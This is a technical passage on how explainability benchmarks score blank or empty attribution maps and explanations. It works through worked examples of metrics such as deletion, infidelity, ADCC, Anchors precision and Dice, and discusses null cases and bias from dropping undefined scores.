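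Whether a faint map counts as blank can depend on a constant in the code. Software usually rescales a map to run from 0 to 1 before displaying or scoring it:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{L - \min(L)}{\max(L) - \min(L) + \varepsilon}$$

Without ε, rescaling a blank map gives 0/0. Lucas and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁸, so a map whose raw values span 2 × 10⁻⁹ has a maximum of only 0.17 after rescaling, even though its pattern may be informative. The formula also turns every constant map into a blank one, including one that gives every pixel an importance of 0.7.

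LIME, which works on any model, can produce zeros through sparsity. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model whose coefficients serve as importance scores. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), the image version uses ridge regression by default, which shrinks coefficients but rarely makes them exactly 0. It then displays the image regions with the largest positive coefficients, usually five, so the picture could be blank if every coefficient were negative, even though none of the scores would be 0.

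Other versions of LIME select features with LASSO, whose penalty drives some coefficients to exactly 0, as *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) describes. A large enough penalty sets them all to 0. A zero coefficient doesn't always mean the feature is irrelevant, because LIME can accidentally drop a feature that is important to the prediction, as *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows.

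### How often it happens

Few studies measure how often explanation methods return a constant map, such as an all-zero one. The clearest count comes from *endoExplain* (2026), which audited colonoscopy heatmaps from Grad-CAM and four related methods and found one constant map among 6,000. The gradient methods in the audit used the score before the softmax, which may help explain the low rate.

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested explanations of a model that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, such as what material the large ball is made of. Grad-CAM returned zero-valued heatmaps "for some data points", and the researchers discarded those points from the analysis.

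One blank map in 6,000 would hardly affect any average. But the rate depends on the method, the layer and the model, so a low rate in one study is weak evidence of a low rate in another. A method designed to withhold doubtful explanations could return blank maps far more often.

### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image has four pixels, each with the value 1, and masking a pixel sets it to 0. The model's output is 0.6*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃, so the fourth pixel has no effect. The object in the image covers pixels 1 and 2. Multiplying each pixel by its weight gives a correct map of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0), and the blank map is (0, 0, 0, 0).

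| Metric | Better if | Correct map | Blank map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ablation effects | higher | 1 | undefined |
| Infidelity, unscaled | lower | 0 | 0.115 |
| Infidelity, scaled | lower | 0 | undefined |
| Relevance mass accuracy | higher | 0.9 | undefined |
| Relevance rank accuracy | higher | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.125 | 0.125 to 0.625 |
| Insertion | higher | 0.875 | 0.375 to 0.875 |
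| Average drop | lower | 23% | 100% |
| Max-Sensitivity, unscaled | lower | 0.06 | 0 |
| Complexity | lower | 0.42 | 0 |
| Entropy | lower | 0.90 | undefined |

For average drop and complexity, the correct map is first divided by its largest value, which gives (1, 0.5, 0.17, 0).

### Correlation with ablation effects

If a map is right, masking pixels with high importance should change the output a lot. Sensitivity-*n*, as Gevaert and colleagues define it, masks random sets of *n* pixels and computes the Pearson correlation between each set's total importance and the resulting fall in output. With *n* = 1, the falls in the example are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, while the blank map's totals are all 0. Pearson correlation divides the covariance of the two lists by the product of their standard deviations. Both quantities are 0 because the blank map's totals don't vary, so the result is 0/0.

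MindSpore, Huawei's deep-learning framework, includes an explainer benchmark that checks for all-zero attribution maps. For such a map, the code logs a warning and sets the correlation to 0. It then rescales the correlation to run from 0 to 1, so the map scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

Giving an all-zero map a correlation of 0 can favor it, because real methods often score lower. A Quantus tutorial reports 20 scores on a similar metric for Integrated Gradients maps of ImageNet photographs. Twelve are negative, and the mean is about −0.02. On another correlation metric in the same tutorial, 19 of 20 are negative and the mean is about −0.24. Under the MindSpore rule, a method that returned nothing would beat Integrated Gradients' average on both metrics. These are demonstration runs with one choice of settings, so they show that a score of 0 can win, but they aren't good evidence about Integrated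 Gradients.

Quantus's warning for the first of these metrics covers the masking value, the number of pixels masked, the number of runs and the effects of normalising a map, but not blank maps.

If the software returns NaN instead of a fill value, the result depends on the averaging function. In Python's NumPy library, `mean` returns NaN for 999 scores and one NaN, while `nanmean` skips the NaN and averages the rest without a warning. *Ties Matter* (2023) found that the same kind of skipping could be exploited in machine translation, where a metric can get difficult cases removed from its evaluation by scoring them as ties.

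Infidelity replaces the correlation with a squared error. For a random perturbation **I** of the image, a map **e** and the resulting fall in output Δ,

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}\left[(\beta\,\mathbf{I}^T\mathbf{e} - \Delta)^2\right] \qquad\qquad \beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{I}^T\mathbf{e}\,\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[(\mathbf{I}^T\mathbf{e})^2]}$$

The factor β puts maps with different units on the same scale. For a blank map, β is 0/0, and the sensible fix is to set it to 0. The score is then the average of Δ². If each perturbation masks one pixel at random, that average is (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0)/4 = 0.115.

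Under the scaled version, 0.115 is also the worst possible score in the example, because β is chosen to minimise the error and setting it to 0 gives any map the same score as a blank one. Without scaling, a bad map can score worse than a blank one. For example, the correct map in reverse order, (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6), has an infidelity of 0.2. Benchmark designers who want to discourage confident wrong answers may therefore prefer the unscaled version, although it is only fair to methods whose maps are in the same units as the model's output.

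### The share of importance in the right place

When the location of the relevant object is known, a benchmark can measure how much of the map's importance falls on it. Arras and colleagues define relevance mass accuracy as the importance inside the object divided by the importance in the whole image. The correct map has 0.9 of its total importance of 1.0 on pixels 1 and 2, so it scores 0.9. The blank map has no importance anywhere, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined.

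*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) uses the complement of mass accuracy, the share of importance that falls outside the object. The two metrics carry the same information for an ordinary map, but they disagree on a blank one if the code adds a tiny constant to the denominator, a common way to avoid dividing by zero. The constant turns 0/0 into 0 for both metrics, which is the worst possible mass accuracy but the best possible share outside the object, so two benchmarks that both add it could put a blank map at opposite ends of the ranking.

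Scoring blank maps as 0 could have changed the rankings in CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues. On the test that counted all objects in the scene as relevant, Grad-CAM had a mean mass accuracy of 0.32 and Deconvnet, an older method, had 0.29. With its blank maps scored as 0, Grad-CAM would have fallen behind Deconvnet if more than about 9% of its maps were blank and Deconvnet's score stayed the same. On the stricter test that counted only the object in the question, Grad-CAM was already last with 0.09, so no penalty could have lowered its rank.

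Other localization benchmarks convert the map into a region by keeping the pixels above a threshold, then compare that region with the object. If the threshold is above 0, a blank map gives an empty region. Lucas and colleagues report three scores of this kind, all based on the overlap between the region and a box around the object. For a blank map, dividing the overlap by the area of the box or by the combined area of the box and the region gives 0. Dividing it by the area of the region gives 0/0.

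Some benchmarks choose each map's threshold with Otsu's method, which finds the value that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. In an all-zero map every pixel is the same, so no threshold can separate them, and the selected region could be empty or cover the whole image, depending on the code.

### Rankings with nothing to rank

Several metrics use only the order of the pixels by importance. For an object of *K* pixels, relevance rank accuracy takes the *K* most important pixels and reports the share that lie on the object. Arras and colleagues define it with strict inequalities, which assumes that no two pixels tie, but all the pixels in an all-zero map are tied.

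Sorting functions return an order even when all the values are tied. If the software breaks ties by position in the file, the blank map's top two pixels in the example are 1 and 2, and it gets a perfect score of 1. If the software breaks them in reverse order, the top two are 4 and 3, and the score is 0. Breaking ties at random gives 0.5 on average, which is the object's share of the image.

In real images that share is usually much smaller. The average target object in the simple CLEVR-XAI questions covers 428 of 16,384 pixels, so random tie-breaking would give a blank map a rank accuracy of about 0.026. Grad-CAM's median on those questions was 0.01, so the blank map would have scored slightly higher on a typical question. Grad-CAM's mean was 0.17, so it did sometimes find the object.

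Deletion has the same weakness, because it masks pixels in order of importance and an all-zero map ranks them all equally. Masking pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order gives outputs of 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, for a mean of 0.125, which is the best possible score. The reverse order gives 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, for a mean of 0.625, and a random order averages 0.375. Insertion starts with an empty image and adds pixels, so its score ranges from 0.375 to 0.875 depending on the order.

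Even breaking ties at random doesn't guarantee that a blank map gets a low score. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) compared versions of these curves on video and found that, for some versions, random maps tended to score higher than maps from certain real methods.

Ties are also much more common than blank maps. In *endoExplain*, only one of the 6,000 maps was constant, but 1,233 (about one in five) had partial ties at a boundary, where some equally important pixels make the cut-off and others don't.

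### Stability and simplicity

An all-zero map scores best on metrics that measure whether a map is stable or simple rather than correct.

Max-Sensitivity makes small changes to the image, recomputes the map and records the largest change in it. If a pixel in the example can change by up to 0.1, the importance of pixel 1 in the correct map can move from 0.6 to 0.66, for a score of 0.06. A method that always returns zeros scores a perfect 0, and so does one that crashes on every image if the software fills in zeros. Gevaert and colleagues first scale every map to a length of 1, which would make the score for a blank map undefined. Replacing the zero length with 1 to avoid the error restores the perfect score.

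Complexity measures how much of the image a map highlights. In the example, it is the average value of the rescaled map, which is 0.42 for the correct map and 0 for the blank one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) points out that an all-zero map gets the best possible Complexity score.

Entropy treats the map as a probability distribution by dividing each value by the total. Lower entropy means importance is concentrated on fewer pixels. The correct map's entropy is 0.90. For the blank map, every division is 0/0. Adding a tiny constant to the total makes every share 0 and the entropy 0, the best possible score. Adding it to each pixel instead makes all four shares 0.25 and the entropy ln 4 = 1.39, the worst possible score.

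### Fake-CAM

Researchers have tested what happens when a method deliberately returns nothing useful. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built Fake-CAM, which ignores the model's prediction and returns a map that is 1 almost everywhere, with a 0 in the top-left corner. They scored it against real methods on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. These are the results for VGG-16, a widely used image classifier:

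| Metric | Better if | Fake-CAM | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | lower | 0.15 | 66.42 | 26.13 |
| Average increase | higher | 45.51 | 5.92 | 24.75 |
| Insertion | higher | 35.70 | 19.56 | 47.00 |
| Deletion | lower | 32.87 | 11.12 | 9.52 |
| ADCC | higher | 0.01 | 53.52 | 81.66 |

Average drop is the percentage of its original confidence that the model loses when given the image multiplied by the map. Average increase is the percentage of images on which confidence rises. Fake-CAM leaves the image almost untouched, so the model loses almost no confidence. It had the best average drop on all six networks in the study.

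A blank map multiplies the whole image by 0, so in the four-pixel example the output falls from 1 to 0, a drop of 100%. Fake-CAM is evidence that an uninformative map can get the best average drop score, but its map is full rather than empty.

The insertion and deletion results are more informative about blank maps. All of Fake-CAM's pixels except the corner are tied, as in a blank map, so a blank map should get similar scores from the same code. On VGG-16, it would do much better than Grad-CAM on insertion and much worse than every real method on deletion. On the other five networks, Fake-CAM did worse than every real method on both metrics.

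### Combining metrics

If a full map wins average drop and an empty one wins complexity, a benchmark can require a method to do well on both. Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, which also includes coherency. Coherency is the correlation between a map and a second map, which the method computes from the image after multiplying it by the first map. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three:

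$$\text{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to 0 if any of its parts is. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and a near-perfect average drop, but its complexity is 100%, the worst possible value, so its ADCC is 0.01.

Fake-CAM ranks below Grad-CAM here mainly because the score uses a harmonic mean. An ordinary average of the same three parts on VGG-16 would put Fake-CAM ahead, 66.6 to 62.4. A blank map's coherency is undefined because the map has no variance. If the software set it to 100%, the ordinary average would be 66.7, but the harmonic mean would be 0 because the drop is 100%.

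ADCC can still give a high score to a map with no information. Domeniconi and colleagues tested HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. Those two pixels give the map some variance and keep it unchanged when the software rescales it to the range 0 to 1. The map's complexity is about 50%, and applying it halves the image's brightness, which may reduce the model's confidence only slightly. If confidence did not drop at all and coherency were perfect, ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, or 75 on the scale of the table above. Across four networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

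Their replacement, ARCC, uses ROAD instead of average drop. ROAD removes the most important pixels first, then separately removes the least important first, and compares the model's confidence in the two cases. When almost every pixel is tied, the two orders should give similar results. HalfCAM, a random map, and a map of almost all ones all got low scores on both ROAD and ARCC.

An all-zero map wasn't among the three. Its ROAD score should also be close to 0 if the software breaks ties at random or breaks them the same way in both passes. But if the code sorts the pixels once and reverses the list for the second pass, the two passes remove different pixels and their results can differ widely. Anyone who adopts ARCC should test it on an all-zero map first, particularly since the map's coherency will be undefined.

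### What other benchmarks do

Gevaert and colleagues test whether each method does significantly better than a baseline that assigns random importance to every pixel. A method that often returned all-zero maps would struggle to pass this test on the deletion metric if ties were broken at random. The test doesn't catch all-zero maps on Max-Sensitivity, where constant zeros easily score better than random numbers.

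The LATEC benchmark in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth et al., 2024) instead scores 17 methods on 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity. It ranks the methods by their median score on each metric, then averages the ranks. Using many metrics makes it harder for one odd formula to decide the result. But if the software replaces 0/0 with 0, a blank map could score extremely well on all six robustness metrics and at least some of the complexity metrics. Medians can also hide occasional blanks, because a few very bad scores barely move them.

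The colonoscopy audit *endoExplain* takes the simplest precaution by exporting the number of constant maps, the largest number of tied pixels and the number of ties at a boundary along with its scores. It also reports how often the highest-scoring pixel missed the lesion across all 1,000 images, regardless of the model's score for each image.

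## When is an empty explanation the right answer?

Returning nothing is correct when a model ignores its inputs, or when a decision would be the same whatever the inputs were. Whether it is correct also depends on the kind of explanation, because a model can have an empty explanation of one kind and a non-empty explanation of another.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's decision whatever values the other features take. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) measures the size of a sufficient reason by counting the features it fixes. Researchers call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation if it is minimal, meaning that dropping any feature would lose the guarantee.

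*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives an example with two binary features. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one feature is 1. For the input (0, 0), the only minimal sufficient reason contains both features, because changing either would change the output. For (1, 1), each feature is enough on its own, so there are two minimal sufficient reasons.

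Now suppose the classifier outputs 1 for all four inputs. No feature needs to be fixed to guarantee the output, so the empty set is the only minimal sufficient reason. A method that returned "feature 1 is 1" would name a feature that has no effect on the output.

An empty explanation can be right even when the features affect the model's score. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) computes the smallest sufficient reasons for linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. For a positive decision, the calculation starts with no features fixed and finds the lowest score any input can get. Suppose the score is 2 + 0.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂, both features lie between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 1 means "approve". The lowest possible score is 1.5, so the model approves everyone and the explanation is empty. If the constant were 1.2 instead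 of 2, the lowest score would be 0.7, and explaining the approval of the input (1, 0) would take one feature.

Cooper and Amgoud reject empty explanations as uninformative under Non-Triviality, one of their desirable properties for an explanation method. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) excludes constant classifiers by definition, requiring at least two classes and at least one input assigned to each. That is reasonable in a theory about how to change a decision, since changing the input never changes a constant classifier's decision. But an auditor can't assume that every model in use meets the definition. If a lending model rejects every applicant, the fact that no feature matters is probably the most important thing to know about it.

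Even under their definition, some decisions have no explanation of a given kind. In one of their examples, a classifier chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It chooses the beach on every hot day and no others, so heat is a necessary reason for the beach. It chooses the cinema for four combinations (freezing or mild with reading, freezing with climbing, mild with skiing), which have no value in common. A method that looks for values necessary for choosing the cinema should therefore return an empty list.

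Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method using only feature values shared by every input in the class must sometimes return either no explanation or an empty one. If a benchmark required a non-empty explanation of this kind for every decision, some of those explanations would have to be false.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features. Let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the features in *S* keep their values and the others vary. With two features, the Shapley value of feature 1 is

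$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\right]$$

In a constant model, *v* is the same for every set, so both brackets are 0. The same is true for feature 2 and for every feature of a larger constant model, so an all-zero attribution map is correct.

Shapley values and sufficient reasons can disagree about which features matter. For Cooper and Amgoud's first classifier at the input (1, 0), averaging over all four inputs gives *v*(∅) = 0.75, *v*({1}) = 1, *v*({2}) = 0.5 and *v*({1, 2}) = 1. The Shapley values are therefore 0.375 for feature 1 and −0.125 for feature 2. Yet feature 2 is in no minimal sufficient reason, because fixing feature 1 at 1 determines the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls such a feature irrelevant.

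The disagreement can cover every feature. In the lending example where everyone is approved, the sufficient reason for approving (1, 0) is empty. But if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.25 for the score. A benchmark therefore has to specify whether the method is explaining the decision or the score before it marks an empty result right or wrong.

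### Empty rules from Anchors

Anchors uses a looser kind of sufficient reason, a rule under which the prediction holds with high probability. *Anchors*, a page in the documentation for Seldon's Alibi library, defines a rule's precision as the probability that the model makes the same prediction for other inputs that satisfy the rule. The search starts from an empty rule and adds conditions until precision reaches a threshold, 0.95 by default. If the model already makes the same prediction for enough inputs without any conditions, the rule stays empty.

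Suppose a bank's model flags a payment if it is both large and foreign. A fifth of payments are large, a fifth are foreign, and the two are independent, so the model flags 4% of payments. For a small domestic payment, the empty rule has a precision of 0.96, so Anchors can return it if the user's threshold is 0.96 or lower. At a threshold of 0.97, the rule would need a condition. For a flagged payment, the empty rule has a precision of 0.04 and either condition alone has 0.2, so the rule needs both.

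Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes an empty anchor as "expected behaviour" and notes that it can be typical of very imbalanced datasets. (Seldon also uses "coverage" for the share of inputs that satisfy a rule. An empty rule has a coverage of 1 in that sense, but it adds nothing to the share of benchmark cases with a non-empty result.)

Some of the empty rules in Fernandes and Rocha's experiments look right, and others must be wrong. They compared Anchors with their exact method on models that can decline to classify an input, and treated declining as a third outcome for Anchors to explain. The table gives the average number of features per explanation.

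| Dataset | Model's decision | Anchors | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | classified | 0.19 | 15.76 |
| Credit Card | declined | 7.56 | 17.33 |
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | classified | 0.16 | 253.2 |
| MNIST, 3s and 8s | declined | 0.00 | 533.0 |

The Credit Card rules for classified inputs averaged 0.19 features, so at least four in five were empty. Fernandes and Rocha attribute this to imbalanced data, which lets the empty rule pass the 95% threshold. The rules for declined inputs support this explanation. The model declined only 0.35% of test inputs, far too few for an empty rule to pass, and Anchors found longer rules for them. The exact method needs about 16 features for classified inputs because its guarantee has to hold for every possible input.

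The empty rules for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, can't all be right. They made up more than four in five of the rules for classified digits and all of the rules for declined ones. An empty rule's precision is the share of inputs with the outcome it explains, and two different outcomes can't each make up 95% of the same inputs. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that the sampling works poorly with so many features (784 pixels) and often defaults to a trivial rule.

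An empty anchor can mean either that the rule needs no conditions to reach the precision threshold or that the search found no rule that reaches it. The anchor's precision can show which is the case. Alibi reports the precision of each rule it returns, including when no rule reaches the threshold and it returns one that fell short. A benchmark could accept an empty anchor as correct only if its precision also passes the threshold on fresh samples.

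### Four possible outcomes

A null case is a benchmark case built so that the correct explanation is known to be empty. With null cases and ordinary cases in the same benchmark, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Method returns nothing | Method returns an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to find | correct empty result | invention |
| Something to find | miss | an explanation that still needs a quality score |

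A benchmark that scores every empty result as 0 counts every case in the left column as a failure. A method that correctly returned nothing for a constant classifier would still get 0. If 0 is also the lowest possible score, as it is with NDF, developers have good reason to make their methods always return something.

A benchmark without null cases, where there is nothing to find, treats every empty result as a miss. Scoring those results 0 is fair if every case really does contain something to find. But for an ordinary neural network, usually nobody knows whether it does, so an empty result could be a miss or the right answer. Such a benchmark also can't detect when a method invents an explanation where there is nothing to find.

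The circuit competition based on MIB tests only whether methods can find mechanisms that exist, because any model that passes the 75% accuracy threshold used by Arad and colleagues must have some mechanism for the task. It doesn't test whether methods return nothing when a mechanism is absent. For example, the linear program that Nikankin and colleagues proposed always returns a complete path from input to output, so it would fail every such case, but this doesn't affect its score.

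Adding models that can't do the task wouldn't be enough to fix this. Such models have no mechanism to ablate, so the denominator of the faithfulness formula would be close to zero for every circuit, including the correct, empty one. Null cases would need a different score, such as the number of edges returned.

### How to build a null case

The simplest null case is a model whose irrelevant features have weights of exactly zero. Setting these weights by hand is better than training a model on data that includes noise, because a trained model usually picks up a small dependence on the noise by chance. If all the weights are zero, the whole explanation should be empty.

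Researchers can also randomize the training labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes an experiment in which a network trained on digits with random labels classified no better than chance. Many methods still produced sensible-looking maps for images of a 0, and for most methods these maps looked very similar to those for a properly trained network.

Whether that network is a null case depends on which question the explanation is meant to answer. It has learned nothing general about what a 0 looks like, so an explanation of how it recognises one should be empty. But its output still depends on the pixels, so a correct map of which pixels affect the output shouldn't be blank. The same is true of a network with random weights.

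*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a similar example with text. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a language model with random weights and looks for signs of sentiment in the activations. Some activations correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, although these correlations should disappear after correcting for the number of tests. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) also predicted sentiment better than chance. That result may be real, because random weights scramble the words without erasing them, so some information about sentiment remains. But it would be wrong to conclude that the network itself works out the sentiment.

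A planted mechanism gives a clearer null case. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* uses two models made with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer, so the true circuit is known. One model reverses a sequence, and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are "x". A benchmark could run an explanation method on such a model, cut the planted connections, and run the method again. The method should return the planted circuit before the cut and an empty explanation after it.

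Switching off a mechanism is harder in an ordinary model because redundant pathways can compensate for its loss. The benchmark's designers would need to check that the behaviour has gone before labelling the case as null.

Null cases can take little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, some need at most one run of the model, for example after scrambling one block of its weights. Comparing a result with 20 randomized versions is enough to get a p-value as low as 1/21, or about 0.048.

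### SQuAD 2.0

Reading-comprehension researchers faced a similar problem. In the original SQuAD benchmark, every question came with a paragraph that contained the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. On an unanswerable question, abstaining scores 1 and any other response scores 0. On an answerable question, abstaining scores 0, and an answer gets credit for matching the reference answer.

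Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted the unanswerable questions to be hard to recognise, so each had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty without naming it and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A careless reader asked for the name of the treaty might give the name of the act. For both people and models, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were the plausible ones included in the paragraph.

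Unanswerable questions generated automatically were much easier for models than those written by people. The best model scored 67.6 on SQuAD 2.0's development set, but 83.0 when the unanswerable questions were made by pairing questions with other paragraphs, and 89.6 when they were made by swapping words according to rules. Null cases for explanation methods could also be too easy. If switching off a mechanism makes a model's output constant, the output's gradients are all zero, and a trivial check will reveal the null case. A better null case would have the model perform another task, so that it has plausible components that a method could pick by mistake.

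Labels can also be wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 questions labelled unanswerable and found that 7% had an answer. About half of the development set has this label, so a perfect system could lose around 3.5 points by answering such questions correctly.

*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) instructs models to output exactly the word "UNANSWERABLE" when a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question. Explanation benchmarks could similarly require an explicit "nothing found", so that a crash or a timeout wouldn't count as a correct empty result. The study also never infers a question's label from whether a model answers it. Likewise, a benchmark shouldn't label a case as null just because the methods tested on it found nothing.

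### Dice overlap

In image segmentation, a model marks the pixels that belong to some object, such as a tumour. The Dice score compares the predicted mask *A* with the true mask *B*:

$$\text{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If the patient has no tumour and the model marks nothing, the true and predicted masks are both empty and their overlap score is 0/0. A common rule is to count this as a perfect 1, and the Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge has done so for scans without one of the tumour regions. By default, the medical-imaging library MONAI instead returns NaN whenever the true mask is empty, which removes the case from the average even if the model marked a tumour that wasn't there.

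Adding a small constant to both the numerator and the denominator also gives two empty masks a score of 1, while adding it only to the denominator gives them 0.

The rule that scores two empty masks as 1 rewards a correct empty result, but if the true mask is empty, one stray pixel gives a Dice score of 0, the same as 10,000 stray pixels. A circuit benchmark with this rule would give a single false edge the same score as a large invented circuit, so it should also report how many edges the method returned.

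### Why the two kinds of case need separate scores

If a benchmark rewards correct empty results, a method can gain points by always returning nothing. On SQuAD 2.0's test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains scores 48.9. The best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 66.3, closer to this baseline than to the human score of 89.5.

The share of null cases can change which method ranks first. The next table compares three invented methods. The first always returns nothing. The second always returns an explanation, which scores 0.7 on average when there is something to find. The third, a cautious method, averages 0.6 on those cases and returns nothing on 80% of null cases.

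| Share of null cases | Always empty | Always answers | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.78 |

Each of the three methods scores highest at some share of null cases, although the methods themselves stay the same. The always-empty method overtakes the method that always answers when null cases pass 41% of the benchmark, and it overtakes the cautious method when they pass 75%.

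A single average also doesn't show what a method is good at. The best model in SQuAD 2.0 scored 66.3. A system could get that score by abstaining on every unanswerable question and scoring only 34 on the answerable ones. It could also get it by scoring 85.8 on the answerable questions, as that model did on the original SQuAD, and abstaining on just 46% of the unanswerable ones.

Scoring the two kinds of case separately solves both problems. The always-empty method gets 0 on ordinary cases and 1 on null cases, whatever the mix. The number of null cases then affects only how precisely the benchmark can measure how often a method invents an explanation. A method that invents nothing in 20 null cases could still have a true invention rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 null cases, the limit falls to about 1%.

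## Does dropping undefined cases inflate the average?

Dropping cases inflates a method's average if the method would have scored worse on them than on the cases that remain. If the dropped cases are typical, the average barely changes, and if they are easier than the rest, it falls.

### The inflation formula

Write *c* for coverage, μ_answered for the answered-only mean, and μ_rest for the mean score the method would have had on the other cases. The true all-case mean weights the two by their shares:

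$$\mu_{\text{all}} = c\,\mu_{\text{answered}} + (1-c)\,\mu_{\text{rest}}$$

Subtracting this from the answered-only mean gives the inflation:

$$\mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{all}} = (1-c)(\mu_{\text{answered}} - \mu_{\text{rest}})$$

Suppose a method answers 70 of 100 cases and averages 0.70 on them.

| Mean it would have had on the other 30 | True all-case mean | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
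| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | −0.06 |

If scores run from 0 to 1, the answered-only mean in this example can be too high by at most 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 and too low by at most 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09. The maximum inflation increases with the method's mean score on the cases it answered.

Dropping blanks gives the same average as filling each one with the method's mean score on the cases it answered. Few benchmark designers would explicitly choose this rule, since it gives a method that averages 0.9 a score of 0.9 for each case it skips, but gives a method that averages 0.5 only 0.5 for skipping the same cases.

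Dropping undefined cases could raise or lower the average, depending on which cases are dropped, so the number of blanks doesn't show the direction of the bias. Dropping timeouts probably raises the average, because Anchors is slowest on long inputs, which are probably also harder to explain well. Dropping Grad-CAM's blank maps could lower it. Those maps tend to come from images that the classifier is almost certain about, and if the object is unusually clear in those images, they are easy cases.

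The formula also assumes that the missing score exists. After a timeout, researchers can find the score by running the method for longer. If rerunning every failure would take too much compute, rerunning a random sample of them gives an unbiased estimate of μ_rest. But if precision is 0/0 because a circuit is empty, more computation won't produce a score. The benchmark's designers then have to choose a score for empty circuits, and that choice determines μ_rest.

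### A method that skips the hard cases

Suppose a benchmark has 70 easy cases and 30 hard ones. Method A answers all 100 and method B answers only the easy ones.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean on the 70 easy cases | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Mean on the 30 hard cases | 0.32 | no answers |
| Answered-only mean | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Mean on shared cases | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Mean with blanks scored 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

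B wins on the answered-only mean, but A wins on the cases they share and also wins when blanks score 0. B's lead of 0.10 splits into two parts:

0.70 − 0.60 = (0.70 − 0.72) + (0.72 − 0.60) = −0.02 + 0.12

The −0.02 is the difference between the methods on the same cases. The 0.12 is how much A's average would rise if A skipped the hard cases too, so it has nothing to do with B's explanations. A's developers could regain first place by deleting 30 explanations.

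Comparing methods on shared cases removes the 0.12, but it gives A no credit for the hard cases it answers. It also becomes less practical with more methods. If ten methods each answer 90% of cases, and their failures are independent, only about 35% of cases have an answer from all ten.

A shared-case comparison can still be biased if a method withholds its own bad answers. Suppose two methods each score 0.4 or 0.8 on any given case with equal probability, independently of each other. One returns every explanation. The other has a perfect quality check and returns only the explanations that score 0.8. On the shared cases, the selective method averages 0.8 and the other averages 0.6, even though these cases are no easier than the rest and the two methods produce equally good explanations before the check. The 0.2 gap comes from the quality check, which may be valuable, rather than from better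 explanations.

### Worst-case and best-case bounds

B's mean over all 100 cases depends on 30 unobserved scores. The mean would be (70 × 0.70 + 30 × 0)/100 = 0.49 if those scores were all 0, and (70 × 0.70 + 30 × 1)/100 = 0.79 if they were all 1. Without further assumptions, we know only that B's mean is between 0.49 and 0.79.

Statisticians call these Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Manski applied them to causal inference in 1990 and later to many other problems. In this approach, a quantity is "partially identified" if the data are compatible with more than one value of it.

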